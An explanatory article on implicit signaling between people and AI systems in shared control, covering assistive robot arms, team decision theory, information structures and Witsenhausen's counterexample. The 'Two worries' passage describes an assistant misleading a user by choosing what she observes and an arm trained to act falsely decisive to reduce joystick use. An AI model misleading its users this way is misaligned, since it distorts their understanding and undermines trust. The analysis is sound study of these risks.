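# Implicit signaling when humans and AI share control of a system

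## What does it mean to communicate through actions?

Implicit signaling is communication through an action that also serves a practical purpose. *Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions* gives the example of two people carrying a sofa. The one walking forward may exaggerate a lift to let the one walking backward know about a staircase. Psychologists study such signals between people, control theorists between automatic controllers, and roboticists between people and machines. Implicit signaling is relevant to AI whenever a person and an AI system act on the same thing and each has observed something the other has not.

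### A person, a joystick and a robot arm

For example, a person with limited use of their hands might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the arm adds its own motion to their commands. The person wants a cup that stands on a table, just to the left of a box of tissues. A clear drinking glass stands in front of both. The arm's camera detects the glass, which the person cannot see from where they sit, but the arm's software does not have the information that the cup is the goal.

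Roboticists call this arrangement shared autonomy. The machine infers what the person wants and blends its own commands with theirs. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version for a joystick-controlled robot arm. The software keeps a probability for each object the person might want. After each joystick command, it raises the probability of the objects the person could plausibly be reaching for with that command. The arm then executes a weighted average of the person's command and its own. Its own command gets more weight as one object becomes more probable and as the gripper gets closer to that object. If the person lets go of the joystick, the arm continues alone.

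Control theory and game theory have precise terms for this situation. Only the person knows the goal, and only the arm knows the position of the glass, so each has private information. A policy is a rule that maps everything a party has observed so far to its next action, for instance "if the glass is ahead and the cup is the likelier goal, pass on the left". Decision makers who share one objective but hold different information form a team. The person and the arm are a team if the designer has given the arm the person's objective, which here is to get the cup into the gripper and keep the glass upright. Mahajan and Mannan (2013) use the name decentralized stochastic control for problems like this one, in which several controllers with different information run one system.

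An information structure specifies who has which information. The encyclopedia entry *Information Structures, the Witsenhausen Counterexample, and Communicating Using Actions* describes it as "who knows what and when do they know it". The "when" matters because actions change what people and machines later observe, as when the arm swings left and the person sees it.

An assistance game models the same relation mathematically, and it applies to software assistants as well as robot arms. A human and an AI assistant share one reward function, which only the human knows at the start. Earlier analyses assumed that both parties saw the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so the model can include the hidden glass. The paper also defines private information precisely. The assistant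 has none if everything it observes can be computed from what the human observes. By this definition, the arm has private information as soon as its camera detects the glass.

### One movement, three jobs

Suppose the arm now bends to the left, earlier and wider than it needs to. The bend advances the task by taking the gripper past the glass and toward the cup. It also probes what the person wants. Someone who wanted the tissues would pull the joystick to the right, so the next command, whatever it is, will sharpen the software's estimate of the goal. The bend also shows the person that the arm is heading for the cup, and the person may guess that something stands in the way.

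Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, give control actions a similar list of roles: control, communication, and making the state of the system easier to estimate from noisy observations. These roles can conflict. A direct path is usually the quickest, but Liu and colleagues point out that when two objects lie in nearly the same direction, an efficient path could lead to either. The user can't tell from the motion which goal the robot arm has inferred, so they keep working the joystick when the arm is right and notice late when it is wrong. Their remedy is motion that a person would be much more likely to produce for the inferred goal than for the goal most easily confused with it. Roboticists call such motion legible and have tested how well people read it.

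A wide bend takes extra time, so a designer would build it into the arm's policy only if the person's better understanding saves more time than the bend adds. Control theorists call this kind of gain a signaling incentive and have a formal test for which information structures can produce one.

### Messages, probes and leaks

The person could say "the cup" instead. Speech uses an explicit channel, which *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (Chen and Gunduz, 2025) defines as a system dedicated solely to communication. The inputs and outputs of an implicit channel have a primary purpose, such as control, and also carry information. Emmons and colleagues make the same distinction in their model by adding a message that the other party observes and that has no other effect on the world, whereas a bend in the arm's path also changes how the arm moves.

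Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, give two reasons not to rely on words. Goals often form a continuum, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut, and people cannot specify these exactly. They also cite earlier work in which requiring explicit communication made collaboration worse. A screen could show the person the software's guess, but Liu and colleagues object that screens need extra hardware and split the user's attention. These points are reasonable, but they come from researchers proposing implicit methods, and they have little force when the user is choosing between one cup and one box of tissues.

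Probing differs from signaling because a party that probes acts to learn something itself. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, traces the idea to the control theorist Feldbaum, who noticed that the controller of an uncertain process has to steer it and also disturb it a little to learn how it responds. Bar-Shalom and Tse later defined control as having a "dual effect" when past actions change both the state and the controller's remaining uncertainty about it. One of Corva's examples is walking closer to a sign to read it, which a person can do alone, whereas signaling requires at least two parties who hold different information.

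Probing for a person's goal has obvious value for an assistive arm. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding task, a method that waited until it was confident of the goal took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and helped only 31% of the time. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) describes an arm that probes through its choice of control mode. Simple joysticks control only a few of an arm's directions at once, so users switch between modes. The software selects the mode in which the person's next command will best separate the candidate goals, and the person only has to push toward the goal as usual. In a pilot study with eight subjects, this reduced the number of button presses.

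Leaks are harder to separate from signals, because the literature uses its terms in conflicting ways. According to *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), some authors call communication implicit when nobody conveys the information deliberately, and others when an action carries the information and context is needed to interpret it. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) quotes a definition of the first kind from Breazeal and colleagues, information "inherent in behavior but which is not deliberately communicated". By that definition, all implicit communication is leakage. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) uses "signaling" for nearly the opposite: intentionally modifying a useful movement, at some disadvantage to the mover, to change what a partner believes. A volleyball player signals by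 exaggerating a pass so that a teammate can see where it will go, but leaks information if their shoulders happen to give the pass away.

Intention is an awkward criterion for a machine, and a more workable one is whether the policy depends on having an audience. To test this, the designer could work out the best policy for the arm again, this time for a person who cannot see it move. If the arm still makes the wide bend because it has to avoid the glass, then whatever the person used to learn from the bend was a leak. If the bend shrinks to the shortest safe detour, the extra width was a signal. The same test applies to people, who are signaling if they push the joystick differently because the arm's software is interpreting the push.

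### How much can one push convey?

A small calculation shows what is at stake. The person now holds the cup in the gripper and wants to set it down on a tray, at a spot θ centimeters to the right of the middle. Before any command, the software's best guess is θ = 0, with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so the guess is typically off by about 2 centimeters. The person pushes the joystick by an amount that corresponds to θ, but their hand trembles, and the software reads

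y = θ + e.

The tremor e is Gaussian noise, which means its values follow a bell curve. Small errors are common, large ones are rare, and errors to the left and right are equally likely. In this example, the variance of e is 1 and the reading is y = 5.

The best estimate lies between the old guess and the reading, closer to whichever is less uncertain. The reading gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which puts the estimate at 0.8 × 5 = 4 and leaves a variance of 0.8. This estimate is best in the sense that it minimizes the expected quadratic cost, which is the squared miss averaged over all the spots that are still possible. Squaring makes a miss of 2 centimeters four times as bad as a miss of 1. If the arm sets the cup down at 4, the expected cost is 0.8, compared with 1.8 at 5 (the raw reading) and 16.8 at 0 (the old guess).

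Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a slightly more general reading, y = uθ + e, in which the controller chooses the input u. The reading reduces the variance from P to P/(1 + Pu²). Setting u = 1 gives 0.8 again. With u = 0 the reading contains only tremor and the variance stays at 4, while u = 2 lowers it to 4/17, or about 0.24. The controller in their model also does the learning, so when it chooses u to sharpen its estimate, that choice is a probe. An arm could do something similar by changing the joystick's setting so that every spot required twice the push.

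The person can do the doubling instead, by deliberately pushing twice as far as the spot requires. If the software accounts for this, the arithmetic is identical and the remaining variance is again 0.24. But the person now makes an extra effort to inform the software, which makes it signaling. A quadratic loss can include this effort by adding the square of the intended push times a weight. That square averages 4 for plain pushes and 16 for doubled ones. With a weight of 0.01, the total loss is 0.84 for plain pushes and about 0.40 for doubled ones, so exaggerating is better. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 1.20 and 1.84, so the person should push normally.

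Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, analyze a much fuller case, in which a leader and a follower jointly steer a system to a target that only the leader knows. Both observe the system's state without noise, and they have no explicit channel. The cost is the sum, over time, of the squared distance from the target and the squared effort of each party. The leader's input consists of ordinary control plus an extra term that encodes the target but acts as a disturbance to the control. The follower subtracts the part of the leader's input that it can predict, treats the rest as a noisy reading of the target, and improves its estimate at every step. In simulations of a system that the leader could steer alone, the cost when it did so was typically more than twice the cost with perfect communication. With well-chosen signaling, the cost came close to that of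 perfect communication.

### Two worries

The follower in those simulations had the leader's code from the start. Joystick users and arms often have no such agreement, so a signal may be unreadable. Suppose the person doubles every push while the software is still set up for undoubled pushes. The software then multiplies the reading by 0.8, and the expected squared miss is 2.08, far worse than the 0.8 expected without signaling. Doubling is a convention, a mapping from actions to meanings that works only if both parties use it. This convention is very simple, but control theorists have known since Witsenhausen's counterexample of 1968 that the policies that perform best can be much less regular. A shared objective doesn't determine which convention to use either, because, as Emmons and colleagues note, an assistance game can have several optimal policy pairs with different ways of communicating.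 Without an agreed convention, a person who sees the arm bend left might conclude that it has selected the cup, that something blocks the straight path, or that the joystick needs recalibrating.

A signal that people find easy to read may still mislead them. Pezzulo and colleagues mention the feint in soccer, where a player exaggerates a movement so that an opponent will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Emmons and colleagues describe a human who takes observations at face value. If a thermometer shows 37 degrees, she acts as though the temperature is 37 degrees and does not ask whether the assistant had a reason for letting her see that number. She can therefore be misled by any policy that selects what she sees. Many users of an assistive arm will let go of the joystick once the arm moves decisively toward a goal. A designer who trained the arm to minimize joystick use could therefore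 end up with one that moves decisively toward the cup even when its software rates the tissues as almost as likely to be the user's goal.

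## When does shared control create an incentive to signal?

A person gains nothing by doubling a joystick push if the arm's software ignores the joystick or already has the target from another source. Control theorists have turned these two observations into a test that can rule out a signaling incentive from the information structure alone, without computing a policy.

### Static teams

Suppose the tray has slid sideways by x centimeters. The person and the arm each have a blurry view of it, and each nudges the gripper once without seeing the other's nudge. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, call this a static team because what each member observes depends on the random state of the world and not on any other member's action. The team would still be static even if the arm acted an hour after the person, provided the person's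 nudge didn't affect what the arm observed.

Radner proved in 1962 that a static team with a quadratic cost and Gaussian uncertainty has exactly one best set of policies, and that these policies are linear. In Ho and Chu's version of the proof, no member's policy can change what the others observe, so the cost is a bowl-shaped function of the policies with a single lowest point. Any set of policies that no member could improve alone must therefore be the best one. Ho and Chu look for it among linear policies. If the arm's nudge is proportional to its reading, the person's best response depends only on the expected values of x and the arm's reading, given the person's own reading. For Gaussian quantities, both expectations are linear in the person's reading, so the best response is linear too.

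A numerical case shows what such a team can and can't do. Let x and the error in each view all have variance 1. The cost is the squared distance between x and the sum of the two nudges, plus half the square of each nudge. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the person's best nudge u:

1.5u + (expected nudge by the arm) = (expected x).

If the person's reading is y, they should expect both x and the arm's reading to be y/2. When both parties multiply their readings by the same factor a, the condition becomes 1.5a + 0.5a = 0.5, so a = 0.25, whereas a person working alone would use 1/3. Each party uses a smaller factor because it can expect the other to contribute, so the two coordinate without communicating. Park and Sahai (2013), in *An approximate solution to the decentralized two-controller infinite-horizon scalar LQG problem*, note that Radner's problem is constructed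 in a way that makes signaling impossible.

### When the observer already knows

Most shared control is not static, because the person sees the arm move and the software reads the joystick. Ho and Chu write the observation of team member i as

z_i = H_i ξ + Σ_j D_ij u_j.

Here ξ contains all the randomness, H_i picks out the part that reaches member i, and D_ij gives the effect of member j's action u_j on what i observes. In a static team every D_ij is zero. Ho and Chu call j a precedent of i if j's action affects i's observation, directly or through a chain of other members. A person who acts several times, with new information each time, counts as several members.

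An information structure is partially nested if, whenever one member can affect what another observes, the second can work out from their own observation everything the first observed (Rotkowitz, 2008, *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality*). Otherwise, the structure is nonclassical. Ho and Chu proved that a partially nested team with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise has a unique best set of policies, all of them linear.

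The proof converts the dynamic team into a static one. Suppose the arm moves, and the person then sees the gripper's new position and has all the data the arm used. The team has agreed on its policies in advance, so the person can put those data into the arm's policy, compute the arm's move exactly, and subtract its effect from what they see. The remainder depends only on ξ. No information is lost, because the person could add the effect back. Doing this for every member, from the earliest to the latest, leaves a static team with the same cost function, so Radner's theorem applies. The policies stay linear when the team reverses the subtractions, because each subtraction removed a linear function of data the member already had.

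Subtracting the effect of the earlier action rules out signaling, and this step requires much less than the full theorem. Ho and Chu point out that it works for any cost function. It also doesn't require Gaussian noise or linear effects, as long as the observer can still undo the effect of the earlier action. But it does require deterministic policies. If the arm chooses between left and right at random, a person who has all its sensor data still can't compute which way it went.

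Partially nested structures are fairly common in engineering. A single controller with perfect memory is one example, if we treat it as a team with a new member at each step who knows everything earlier members observed. Controllers on separate systems can also form a partially nested structure, as long as data travel between them at least as fast as the effects of their actions. Ho and Chu also describe two controllers on neighboring systems that share all their data with a delay of one step, which is enough when physical effects also take one step to get from one system to the other. If a third system affects the first only through the one between them, the controllers of the first and third systems can share data with a delay of two steps.

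Rotkowitz shows that, wherever both notions apply, partial nesting is equivalent to another condition called quadratic invariance, which a designer can check for each sensor and each pair of parties. For example, if the arm's actions affect a sensor that the person reads, the person must also have access to every measurement that the arm's policy uses. When the condition holds, the search for the best linear policy is also convex, so a numerical search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

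### Two necessary conditions

The joystick example from the previous section, with a spot θ of variance 4 and a tremor of variance 1, shows why both parts of the test matter. Let the person multiply each push by any factor g. What the software can learn depends on the arrangement:

- If the software doesn't read the joystick, its uncertainty about θ stays at 4 for every g.
- If it reads the joystick but also has θ, perhaps because the person tapped the spot on a screen, its uncertainty is 0 for every g. Subtracting gθ from the reading leaves only the tremor.
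- If it reads the joystick and does not have θ, its uncertainty is 4/(1 + 4g²), which shrinks as g grows.

The person can change what the software learns only in the last arrangement. For this to happen, the person's action has to affect what the software observes, and the software must not already know what the person knew when choosing that action.

These conditions are necessary for a signaling incentive but not sufficient, because signaling must also reduce the rest of the loss by more than the pushes add to it. If the average squared push again enters the loss with weight k, its best value is 2/√k − 1. At k = 0.01 this is 19, which means multiplying each push by about 2.2. At k = 4 and above, the person does best not to push at all, even though the information structure is just as nonclassical as at k = 0.01.

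### Signals that stay linear

A nonclassical structure doesn't imply a complicated code either. Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* compares several problems with the same nonclassical structure but different cost functions. In the robot-arm version, the person observes a Gaussian quantity x and chooses an action u₀. The arm receives u₀ plus noise and chooses u₁.

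One of these problems is the Gaussian test channel, with cost ku₀² + (u₁ − x)². It is the joystick example again, with x in place of θ: the push costs effort, and the arm tries to hit the spot that only the person knows. One might hope that some clever code would convey the spot better than a proportional push with the same effort. Başar rules this out with information theory. The arm's choice can't contain more information about x than the noisy reading does. If α is the average squared push and the noise has variance 1, the reading carries at most ½ log(1 + α). To get the average squared miss down to β when x has variance 4, the arm needs at least ½ log(4/β). Comparing the two gives

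β ≥ 4/(1 + α).

A plain push has α = 4 and a doubled push has α = 16, so the bounds are 0.8 and 0.24. The proportional pushes meet these bounds exactly, so no other code can do better for the same effort.

Witsenhausen's counterexample has the cost k(u₀ − x)² + (u₁ − u₀)². Here x is the gripper's initial distance from the middle of the tray. The person sees x and moves the gripper to u₀, which takes some effort. The arm then gets a noisy reading of u₀ and applies a correction u₁, which takes no effort and should cancel the remaining distance. For some values of k and the variance of x, the best policies are nonlinear.

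Expanding (u₁ − u₀)² gives the term −2u₀u₁, a product of the two decisions. The test channel has no such term. Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that linear policies are optimal for this family of problems whenever the product term is absent. In that case, the arm has to estimate a fact about the world that the person can't change. When the term is present, the arm's best correction also depends on where the person put the gripper, which the person can make easier to guess, for example by using only a few agreed positions.

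The condition covers only cases where each quantity is a single number. Başar reports that linear policies are generally not optimal for the test channel when the variables are vectors, so the result may not carry over to a joystick with two axes. A product term also doesn't always make the best policies nonlinear. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) found exactly when the best policies are linear in Witsenhausen's own problem. They write σ for the standard deviation of x, set the noise variance to 1 and weight the person's effort by k². If σ is at most ½, linear policies are best for every positive k. For larger σ, they are best only when k is above a threshold, which rises toward 2 as σ grows. At the usual benchmark of σ = 5 and k = 0.2, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98, so k is far below it and the best policies are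 nonlinear.

Changing how the team measures success can also make linear policies optimal again. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, keeps the setup but replaces the average loss with a worst case, the largest possible ratio between the size of the outcome and the size of the disturbances. Linear policies are then optimal for every choice of the constants. The arm must do nothing when its reading is zero, because otherwise tiny disturbances would produce an enormous ratio. An adversary who picks the disturbances can therefore choose noise that exactly cancels the gripper's position, so the arm reads zero and does nothing, whatever code the person used. Rotkowitz shows that a linear pair of policies can always match the resulting ratio. Nonlinear codes help in Witsenhausen's original problem because random noise rarely cancels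 the position in this way.

Whether the best policy is linear therefore doesn't show whether it involves signaling. The test channel is all signaling, and its best policy is linear. Rotkowitz's 2008 paper cites an example by Stoorvogel in which a single controller with all the information does better with a nonlinear policy, because the cost function depends on peak values rather than averages of squares. A designer should look at the information structure to see whether signaling can help, but also needs to look at the cost function to see what form the signal will take. This can be very hard for nonclassical structures in general. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) proves that jointly learning what to do and what to communicate is computationally intractable in such settings.

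Başar also considers the case where the two parties are opponents. He reverses the sign of the person's term in Witsenhausen's objective function, so the person tries to maximize what the arm tries to minimize. The best policies for both are then linear. The conflict makes the problem easier because neither party has any reason to build a code that helps the other.

### A test for games

People and machines often have goals that overlap only partly, as with an arm whose designer trained it to minimize joystick use. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, offer a test that allows for different goals and doesn't require linear dynamics or Gaussian noise. The test applies to a multi-agent influence diagram, which *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) defines as a set of agents and a network of arrows without loops. The arrows connect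 three kinds of node: chance nodes for random facts, decision nodes for choices, and utility nodes for what each agent gets. An arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it chooses.

Pfeffer and Gal ask when an agent has any reason to care which action it takes. They find four reasoning patterns, each corresponding to a pattern of paths in the diagram. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes the patterns in words, and the robot arm can illustrate all four.

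The simplest reason for the arm to move is direct effect, where a path of arrows leads from the arm's decision to its own utility without passing through anyone else's decision. An arm that scores points for getting the gripper to the cup has this reason.

Manipulation, used here as a technical term with no moral meaning, applies when the arm's utility depends on what the person does and the arm can change what is best for the person. In the diagram, arrows run from the arm's decision to the person's decision and utility, and from the person's decision to the arm's utility. Suppose the arm scores points only when the joystick is at rest. It could move faster whenever the person lets go, so the person, who notices this and wants the cup soon, lets go. The arm hides nothing from the person in this example, and an employer who offers overtime pay fits the same pattern. The section on when signaling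 becomes manipulation covers moral definitions.

Signaling requires the arm to have information that matters to both parties, which here is the position of the glass. In the diagram, arrows run from the glass's position to the arm's decision, because the arm knows where the glass is, and to both utilities, because a spilled drink is bad for everyone. Another arrow runs from the arm's decision to the person's decision, because the person watches the arm move, and a final arrow runs from the person's decision to the arm's utility. The arm then has a reason to let its path depend on where the glass is, because the path may change what the person does next.

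In revealing-denying, the arm controls whether the person gets a piece of information. For example, the arm may open or block the person's view of the table by raising or lowering its elbow. Unlike in signaling, it doesn't need to have detected the glass. In the diagram, the glass and the arm's decision both have arrows into a chance node for the person's view. That node has an arrow into the person's decision, which affects the arm's utility, and the glass matters to the person.

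One decision can fit several patterns. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) applies an automatic version of the test to a repeated game in which a principal makes offers and an agent chooses how hard to work. Every decision in the game directly affects the payoff of the player who makes it. The agent's effort in the first round also signals what type of worker they are, and the principal can choose a first offer that reveals this type. The algorithm finds these patterns, but the researchers supply the explanations for them.

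Pfeffer and Gal prove that any agent that cares about its decision fits at least one of the four patterns, as long as all agents play "well-distinguishing" strategies. In such a strategy, an agent never bases a decision on a distinction that makes no difference to its own utility. An agent that fits a pattern would care about its decision under some payoffs and probabilities, but not necessarily those of the game at hand. Like partial nesting, the diagram can show that an incentive is possible, but not that it is large enough to matter.

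The assumption about strategies can exclude some Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, though it always leaves at least one. In a card game that Antos and Pfeffer analyze, player A sees whether a card is high, medium or low and announces a value to player B, truthfully or not. B earns $30 for guessing the card. A earns $10, $5 or $1 if B guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is. Since the card doesn't affect A's payoff, A has no reason to report it, and B should ignore the announcement and guess at random. A then earns $5.33 on average. In another equilibrium, A always announces "high" and B always believes it. A earns $10, and B loses nothing, since "high" is right as often as any other guess. The assumption excludes this equilibrium because B responds to announcements that carry no information. People who use machines may well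 do the same out of habit, so a machine may be able to influence its user by sending signals even when a diagram shows no reason to signal.

The test also needs some care when the parties form a team. Because they share one utility, almost every action affects it directly, so completeness helps little. Looking for the signaling pattern separately is more useful.

### Three versions of the robot arm

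Suppose first that the person sees all the sensor data, including the camera's detection of the glass and the joystick readings. The arm's motion still affects what they observe, but they already have all the information the arm's policy uses. They can predict the bend and subtract it, so the arm has nothing to signal. The diagram gives the same answer, because the glass now has its own arrow to the person's decision and the arm's path adds no information about it. Under Emmons and colleagues' definition, too, such an assistant has no private information.

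In practice, a camera feed alone isn't enough for this result to hold, because the theorem assumes the person has memorized the arm's policy and can run it in their head. A real user may overlook the glass in the video or not know how the software plans a path around it, so a wide bend could still help them. The arrangement also removes only the arm's incentive to signal. The arm still isn't given the goal, so if the person pushes the joystick before the arm's next move, the team as a whole is not partially nested.

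Without the sensor data, the person sees only the arm's motion. The arm's path affects what the person observes, but the person doesn't know where the glass is, so partial nesting fails and the signaling pattern is present. Whether a wider bend is worthwhile depends on what the person could do with the information. If they are about to push the gripper straight toward the glass, the incentive may be strong. If they have let go of the joystick for good, the incentive disappears because their decisions no longer affect the outcome.

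In the third version, the arm sees the joystick but not the goal. The person holds the private information, and both tests allow an incentive for the person to signal. The best way to push depends on how the arm uses the push. If the software only reads the push and then moves the arm by itself, the cost has no product term. For a single Gaussian coordinate, such as a spot along the tray, a proportional push is then the best possible code. But shared autonomy usually executes a blend of the two commands. If the gripper's movement is wu₀ + (1 − w)u₁, where u₀ is the person's command, u₁ the arm's and w the weight on the person's, the squared distance to the goal contains the product 2w(1 − w)u₀u₁. Bansal and Başar's guarantee then no longer applies, and the best way to push may be nonlinear.

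## Why can the best signaling policy be nonlinear?

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a control problem with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise in which a crude nonlinear rule beats every linear one. Linear policies are optimal in such problems when a single controller has perfect memory, and control theorists had good reason to expect the same in every other case. Witsenhausen's problem has only two decisions, but its information structure is not partially nested. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, quote the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho: "the simplest problem becomes the hardest problem." An optimal pair of policies exists, but nobody has found it for the standard version.

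### Two decisions and one noisy reading

As before, the person moves the gripper from its starting position x, which only they can see, to u₀. Positions are in centimeters from the middle of the tray, positive to the right, and x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The arm's software then gets the reading

y = u₀ + e,

where the noise e has variance 1, and moves the gripper back by u₁. The team tries to minimize the expected value of

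k²(u₀ − x)² + (u₀ − u₁)².

The first term is the person's effort. The second is the squared distance from the middle at the end.

The person sees perfectly, but their movements add to the total cost, while the arm sees poorly and its movements add nothing. If the arm also knew x, the person could leave the gripper alone and the arm would take it straight to the middle, for a total cost of zero. The cost therefore comes entirely from the problem's information structure.

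For any policy the person uses, the arm's best correction is the expected value of u₀ given the reading. The hard part is choosing the person's policy. Researchers usually study the case σ = 5 and k = 0.2. The effort weight k² is then 0.04, so a squared centimeter of pushing counts a twenty-fifth as much as a squared centimeter of miss.

### Linear policies barely help

If the person does nothing, the arm has to estimate a position with variance 25 from a reading with noise variance 1, which leaves a variance of 25/26, or 0.9615. If the person instead pushes the gripper to the middle, the arm has nothing left to do, and the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

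A linear policy lies between these extremes. The person keeps a fraction t of the original distance, so u₀ = tx, and the cost is

(1 − t)² + 25t²/(25t² + 1).

Going halfway gives a total of 0.25 + 0.86 = 1.11, which is worse than either extreme. The second term, the arm's expected squared miss, stays close to 1 until the remaining spread is about as small as the noise. At t = 0.2 the spread equals the noise, but the expected squared miss is still 0.5 and the person's effort term is already 0.64.

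Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, give the exact minimum. It occurs at two values of t,

t = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4k²)),

which here are 0.958 and 0.042. The person should move the gripper either about 4% or about 96% of the way to the middle. Both choices cost 1 − k² = 0.96, which is 0.16% less than doing nothing. The standard case is an especially bad one for linear policies, because kσ equals the standard deviation of the noise. Zhu and Başar point this out themselves. The numbers below therefore show how large the advantage of nonlinear policies can be, and a typical case may be less dramatic.

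### Two agreed positions

Now suppose the person moves the gripper to +4 if it starts on the right and to −4 if it starts on the left. If it starts at 1, the person pushes it to 4, three centimeters in the wrong direction.

On average this takes less effort than one might expect, because the average distance from the middle is 5√(2/π), or 3.99. The average squared push is

25 − 8 × 3.99 + 16 ≈ 9.08,

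and multiplying by 0.04 gives an effort cost of 0.3634. Centering the gripper would require an average squared push of 25.

The arm uses only the sign of its reading. It moves the gripper 4 centimeters left if the reading is positive and 4 centimeters right otherwise. It moves the wrong way only if noise shifts the reading by more than 4 centimeters toward the opposite side, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. The gripper then ends up 8 centimeters from the middle, so these errors add about 64 × 0.00003 = 0.002 to the expected cost. Zhu and Başar use a cruder bound of 0.0108 for these errors, which is easy to prove by hand and puts the total cost below 0.3742. With either figure, the total is less than 40% of the best linear policy's cost.

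Witsenhausen's own rule used the positions +5 and −5, which gives a cost of 0.4043. The best pair of positions lowers the cost to about 0.3648. The arm can also do slightly better than following only the sign of its reading, y. For the positions +4 and −4, its best correction is 4 tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve, so the correction is smaller when the reading is close to zero and the side is in doubt.

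### From two positions to sloped steps

With two positions, the person still has to make long pushes when the gripper starts near the middle or far out. Adding positions reduces the effort but brings neighboring positions closer together. If the positions are evenly spaced d centimeters apart and the person always moves to the nearest one, the average squared push is close to d²/12. The arm picks the wrong position when the noise exceeds d/2.

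With a spacing of d = 5, the person's effort adds 0.08 to the loss and misreadings add 0.31. With d = 10, misreadings almost vanish, but effort adds 0.33. With d = 7, effort adds 0.163 and misreadings add 0.023, for a total of 0.186, which is much lower than with either of the other spacings.

A policy that maps a whole range of starting points to one position is a quantized policy, and its graph is a staircase. Giving each step a slight slope improves it further. Suppose the person covers only a fraction 1 − s of the distance to the agreed position. If the arm still assumes the exact position, each squared centimeter of the original distance now costs

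k²(1 − s)² + s².

Near s = 0, a small slope saves effort in proportion to s, while the arm's extra error grows only with s². The minimum is at s = k²/(1 + k²), about 0.038, and it saves roughly 4% of the effort. With so small a slope, the steps of the staircase look flat at first glance.

Numerical searches find the same shape. In *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) assumed no particular shape for the policy, and their search produced four sloped steps on each side of zero, at a cost of 0.16692462. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2020) reports seven slightly sloped steps in all, at a cost of 0.1712.

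Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found a policy with a slightly lower cost using a method borrowed from statistical physics. The method starts with a single straight piece and a lot of randomness in how starting points are matched to pieces. As the program lowers the randomness, pieces split in two, and each split adds a step. The resulting policy has five sloped steps on each side of zero and a cost of 0.16692291. Its steps are exactly straight, but the method can only build policies from straight pieces, so this is little evidence about whether the optimal steps are straight.

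| The person's policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the gripper alone | 0.9615 |
| Best linear policy | 0.9600 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.4043 |
| Move to +4 or −4 | below 0.3742 |
| Best two positions | about 0.3648 |
| Level steps, 7 cm apart | about 0.186 |
| Four sloped steps on each side (Kron and colleagues) | 0.16692462 |
| Five sloped steps on each side (Mehmetoglu and colleagues) | 0.16692291 |

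Researchers kept competing over these last digits, although they have no practical value. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) credits an algorithm that Tseng and Tang published in 2017 with the lowest cost on record. The algorithm alternates between two ways of improving a policy. One slightly adjusts the output for each starting point, and the other tries the outputs that the policy already uses for nearby starting points. The second method can move a point from one step of the staircase to the next, which small adjustments alone would rarely do.

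### Why less information can be enough

The arm gets less information about x from the +4/−4 code than it would if the person did nothing. If the person leaves the gripper alone, the reading carries ½ log₂(26) ≈ 2.35 bits about x. Under the code, it carries at most one bit, which is the side the gripper started on.

The arm needs to estimate the gripper's current position, though, not x, and the person's push has made that position much simpler to estimate. Before the push, the gripper could be anywhere along the tray, and even 2.35 bits leave an error about as large as the noise. After the push, there are only two possible positions, and one bit is enough to tell them apart. In Başar's test channel, by contrast, the arm has to estimate the original x, which the person can't simplify.

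Simple positions aren't enough, because the arm still has to find out which of the two the gripper is in. There is no explicit channel, so the gripper's position has to convey the message, and the distance between the agreed positions determines how reliably the arm can read it through the noise. Positions at +1 and −1 would be just as simple as +4 and −4, but the reading would have the wrong sign 16% of the time. The person's push therefore both controls the gripper and communicates with the arm. Sending the message this way takes the person effort, but the arm can undo the displacement without any effort.

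A linear policy can make the position less uncertain only by multiplying x by a small number, which also weakens the signal relative to the noise. A staircase policy can keep its steps far apart while removing nearly all the variation within each step.

### How large can the gap become?

As Grover and colleagues report, Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that quantized policies can beat the best linear policy by an arbitrarily large factor. The calculations above show why. If σ grows while kσ stays at 1, k shrinks and the best linear cost, 1 − k², approaches 1. With evenly spaced positions, the effort costs about k²d²/12. If the spacing d grows slowly enough, this cost goes to zero while misreadings become vanishingly rare, so the quantized policy's total cost approaches zero.

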